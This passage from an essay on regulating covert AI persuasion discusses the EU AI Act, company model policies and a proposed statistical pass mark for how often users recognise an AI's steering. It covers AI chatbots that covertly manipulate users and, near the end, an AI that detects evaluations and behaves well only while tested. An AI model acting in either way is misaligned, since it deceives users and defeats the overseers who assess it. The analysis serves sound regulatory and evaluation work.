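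Poor self-knowledge may be a useful warning sign of manipulation even if it isn't a harm in itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that relying on it can sometimes backfire. The more often harmless AI also leaves users with poor self-knowledge, the less useful the sign is. Suppose that 10 of 100 chatbots steer people dishonestly, and that users of eight of those 10 get low scores for self-knowledge. If users of 36 of the 90 honest chatbots also get low scores, mostly because they forget their sources, then eight of the 44 chatbots whose users score low are dishonest. That is about 18%, not much higher than the 10% among all the chatbots.

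A test that asks only about steering might do better. Suppose it gives low scores to the same eight dishonest chatbots but to only nine honest ones, whose users wrongly suspect them of steering. Then eight of the 17 low-scoring chatbots, or 47%, are dishonest. These figures are invented, but there is good reason to expect a difference in this direction, because people forget honest teachers as well as dishonest ones. A low score for source memory is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a low score for noticing steering. Either should lead an evaluator to read the AI's instructions and transcripts.

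Carroll and colleagues go further and say that manipulation probably requires covertness. If they are right, users who fully understand an AI's influence aren't being manipulated, but users who don't understand it may or may not be. Open pressure and misleading claims can do harm whether or not they count as manipulation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the AI is safe.

Self-knowledge doesn't work as a general condition for safety, because the tutor is a counterexample. A narrower condition is easier to defend: if an AI is working for someone other than the user, she should be able to learn this while she is still deciding. The tutor and the partisan chatbot meet this condition, but the shopping assistant doesn't. An evaluator would have to check the chatbot's honesty separately. The argument from autonomy supports the narrower condition, which doesn't require people to remember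 anything a month later or to know which sentence persuaded them. An on-screen notice from the company isn't enough to meet it, however. In the book experiment, most people who saw a warning and labels still reported no bias, so an evaluator would have to ask users during the conversation whom they think the AI is working for.

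## Writing a self-knowledge criterion into rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, already bans some influence that people don't notice, but only when it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

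The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe subliminal techniques as capable of influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and opinions. Read literally, this could cover much ordinary persuasion, including the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's shop. Most of the examples are much narrower, such as images flashed too quickly to see, but one is misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. A shopping assistant that praises sponsored books and describes the rest flatly does something similar.

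The Commission also explains that an informed decision requires people to understand the AI's possible effects on their behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had proposed in 2023 that understanding the AI's influence should be part of the definition. The Commission's explanation is the closest the guidelines come to requiring self-knowledge, but a person can understand that a chatbot might influence them and still be wrong about whether it did.

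The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. It can also apply when nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data. If the manipulation is incidental, the ban doesn't cover the system as long as its provider has taken suitable precautions.

The ban probably wouldn't cover the tenants' group that uses a chatbot to hide its role in the rent case. Hiding its role might count as deception, and the European Commission includes the forming of opinions in its account of impaired decisions. But the harms described in the Commission's *Recital 29* are important adverse effects on people's health or finances, and it is hard to see how coming to support a rent cap would qualify. Buying an unwanted book wouldn't qualify either. The ban is much more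 likely to apply to a chatbot that covertly steers someone into an investment that loses her savings.

An authority applying the ban would have to consider what people would otherwise have decided, but it wouldn't have to settle this for each person. When a system affects a group, the Commission asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of that group. A randomised experiment is well suited to answering this, even though it can't identify which customers the AI swayed.

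The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced enforcement action.

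### Rules that require only a disclosure

Two other EU rules require companies to tell people something but don't test whether it helps them notice influence.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it catch influence people can't detect? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet the other conditions | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbot providers must ensure that people are informed that they are talking to an AI | No |
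| Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor | No, but people can learn who is behind the message |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the kind of label it requires made almost no difference to the chatbot's influence.

The regulation on political advertising comes closer to the condition defended in the last section, that people should be able to learn whom an AI is working for while they are still deciding. When advertisers use personal data to choose their audience, it also requires them to explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they suggest applying its logic to them by requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions. They would make these disclosures binding and open to audit, because a company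 could misreport its chatbot's purpose.

Campaigns may have good reason to resist this. Compared with participants who saw only the AI label, those who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

A label doesn't exempt a company from Article 5 either. The Commission treats labels as a way of reducing deception, but acknowledges that a labelled chatbot may still distort people's decisions.

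### What AI companies have committed to

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

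In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the updated version leaves these "red lines" unchanged. He also quotes a passage on judging what people really want, under which the model may point out something a user would regret overlooking but shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as one she has already made. This rules out steering her on the grounds that she would agree in the end.

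By default the model should approach questions objectively, but users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. The tenants' group could therefore tell a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to argue for the rent cap. Telling it to hide this purpose would be harder to reconcile with the Spec's values of honesty and transparency.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, describes new guidance on how models use memories and earlier conversations. A model should answer fully and correctly if a user asks how it used this information. A user who suspected that the chatbot had tailored its arguments to her could then find out by asking. But a user who hasn't noticed anything has no reason to ask, and the answer would tell her what information the model used without showing whether it changed her mind. OpenAI acknowledges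 that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This self-applied test is a sensible check on Claude's methods, but a user may still fail to notice an influence that Claude would have been comfortable disclosing.

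Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. This threshold concerns how much a model can change people, which an evaluator could measure without asking them what they noticed.

None of these company policies or EU rules sets a pass mark for what users know about their own changes of mind.

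### A possible pass mark

A regulator could write one as follows:

*When an AI steers people toward a view or choice, the share who recognise the steering must not be more than 10 percentage points below the share who recognise it from a human persuader under the same conditions.*

The quantity to measure is the shortfall:

shortfall = share who recognise the human's steering − share who recognise the AI's steering

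In the invented study of the rent cap, the shortfall was 25 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 32. The whole interval lies above 10 points, so the AI fails, even allowing for the small number of human persuaders.

Other results would be less clear. The table assumes 400 people in each group and a human persuader whom 55% recognise.

| Shortfall | 95% interval | Result with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
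| 25 points | 18 to 32 | Fails |
| 12 points | 5 to 19 | Inconclusive |
| 2 points | −5 to 9 | Passes |

The rule has to state what happens when the result is inconclusive. If an AI failed only when the whole interval was above 10, a developer could avoid failing by running a very small study. With 50 people per group instead of 400, the same 25-point shortfall would have an interval of about 6 to 44. A better rule would require the developer to show that the whole interval lies below 10. Medical researchers do much the same in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

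This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who may need a large study to meet the criterion. If people recognised the AI's steering as often as the human's, a study with 400 people per group would have only about an 80% chance of showing that the shortfall in recognition was below 10 percentage points. If the true shortfall were 5 points, the developer would need nearly 1,600 people per group for the same chance.

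False alarms could also change the result. Suppose, as before, that 25% of people would have raised a false alarm about a neutral human, compared with 12% for the neutral AI. After correcting for false alarms, about 40% of people would have noticed the human's steering and 20% the AI's. The shortfall would be about 20 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 29. Allowing for the small number of human persuaders would push the lower end below 10, turning a clear failure into an inconclusive result.

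The regulator could use d′ instead of corrected shares. The two measures involve different assumptions about how people come to answer yes, so the regulator should choose one before the study begins. It should also require a neutral human group.

### Who should choose the margin

What the margin should be depends on how much extra unnoticed steering people are willing to accept from an AI. A statistician can't decide that, but can work out how many participants a study needs for a given margin. If a million people talked with a persuasive AI, a shortfall of 10 percentage points would mean that 100,000 more of them failed to recognise the steering than if they had talked with human persuaders.

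A legislature or a regulator that answers to the public should choose the margin, not the developer, which benefits from a generous one. It should consult people who use these systems before choosing. It should also set the figure before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the developer will argue for whatever margin its product meets.

There is no special reason to set the margin at 10 points for every use. A regulator might allow 10 for books but only 5 for voting or medical decisions, where a mistake does more harm. A single AI system can reach many people, which is another reason for a strict margin. But a margin of zero would not work, because an AI whose steering was exactly as noticeable as a person's would pass only about one time in 40, by luck.

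The regulator should also set a minimum share of people who must recognise the steering, whatever the human baseline. Otherwise, if only 20% of people recognised a human persuader's steering, an AI could meet the 10-point margin when just 10% recognised the AI's steering. As argued in the last section, people's failure to notice one another's influence doesn't show that such low recognition is acceptable.

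The regulator also has to decide who runs the test. The company that supplies an AI model may not know that a tenants' group has instructed the model to promote a rent cap. In its guidelines, the Commission expects each operator to take the measures it is best placed to take. Under that approach, the tenants' group would test its finished chatbot, and the supplier would test the model with standard persuasive instructions written by the regulator.

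### How a developer could pass without informing anyone

Suppose the developer of the failing AI adds an obvious sales pitch for its premium subscription to every conversation. Many people now say that the chatbot was trying to influence them, even though they still haven't noticed the steering on rents. If half of those who would have said "no" change their answer, the share saying "yes" rises from 30% to 65%, above the human's 55%.

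The developer could instead train its users. Before their first chat, they might have to pass a quiz whose correct answer is "This assistant may be trying to influence me". They could then repeat the sentence to an evaluator whether or not anyone had steered them. Comparison with a neutral AI exposes both tricks, provided that its users see the same sales pitch or take the same quiz:

| | Steered people who say yes | Unsteered people who say yes | Estimated share who noticed |
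|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| AI with a sales pitch | 65% | 56% | 20% |
| AI with a quiz | 90% | 88% | 17% |
| Human persuader | 55% | 12% | 49% |

(The last column applies the earlier correction for false alarms. The figures are again invented.)

If the neutral AI had no sales pitch, its false-alarm rate would stay at 12%, and the estimate for the AI with the pitch would rise from 20% to 60%. The regulator should therefore require the two versions to differ only in the steering.

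The evaluator should also ask people which subject the chatbot was trying to influence them on, and in which direction. Someone who mentions only the subscription has not recognised that the chatbot was steering them on rents. The yes-or-no question in the invented study names the rent cap, but a user annoyed by a sales pitch may still answer it based on how pushy the chatbot seemed overall.

A disclosure that appears only when the AI is steering is harder to judge, because people may repeat it without understanding it. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, almost everyone who saw the plain AI label could recall it afterwards, so people could probably learn to repeat a sentence about an AI's purpose just as well. A comparison with the neutral group wouldn't reveal this problem, because that group would have no such sentence to repeat. An evaluator could ask people to explain in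 their own words whom the chatbot works for, what it is steering them to think and what it might have left out. If they can answer, the disclosure has worked, even if they learned everything from a banner.

Disclosures may also lose their effect as people get used to them, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn. The evaluator should therefore test people who have used the product for months as well as newcomers.

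A developer could also lower the human baseline. If it hired unusually subtle persuaders whose steering only 35% of people recognised, the AI's 30% would leave a shortfall of 5 points. The regulator could prevent this by commissioning one human baseline for all developers to use, with persuaders and topics that no developer had chosen. It would need to measure the baseline again whenever the questions or the type of participant changed.

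The AI itself might behave differently during the test. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such an AI might steer people openly during a test and subtly at other times. Evaluators should test the version the public uses, through ordinary accounts where possible, and compare the test transcripts with a sample of real conversations.

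None of these safeguards would stop the partisan chatbot from the last section, which announces its purpose and then misleads people about a study of rents. A regulator would still need a separate rule on honest methods.
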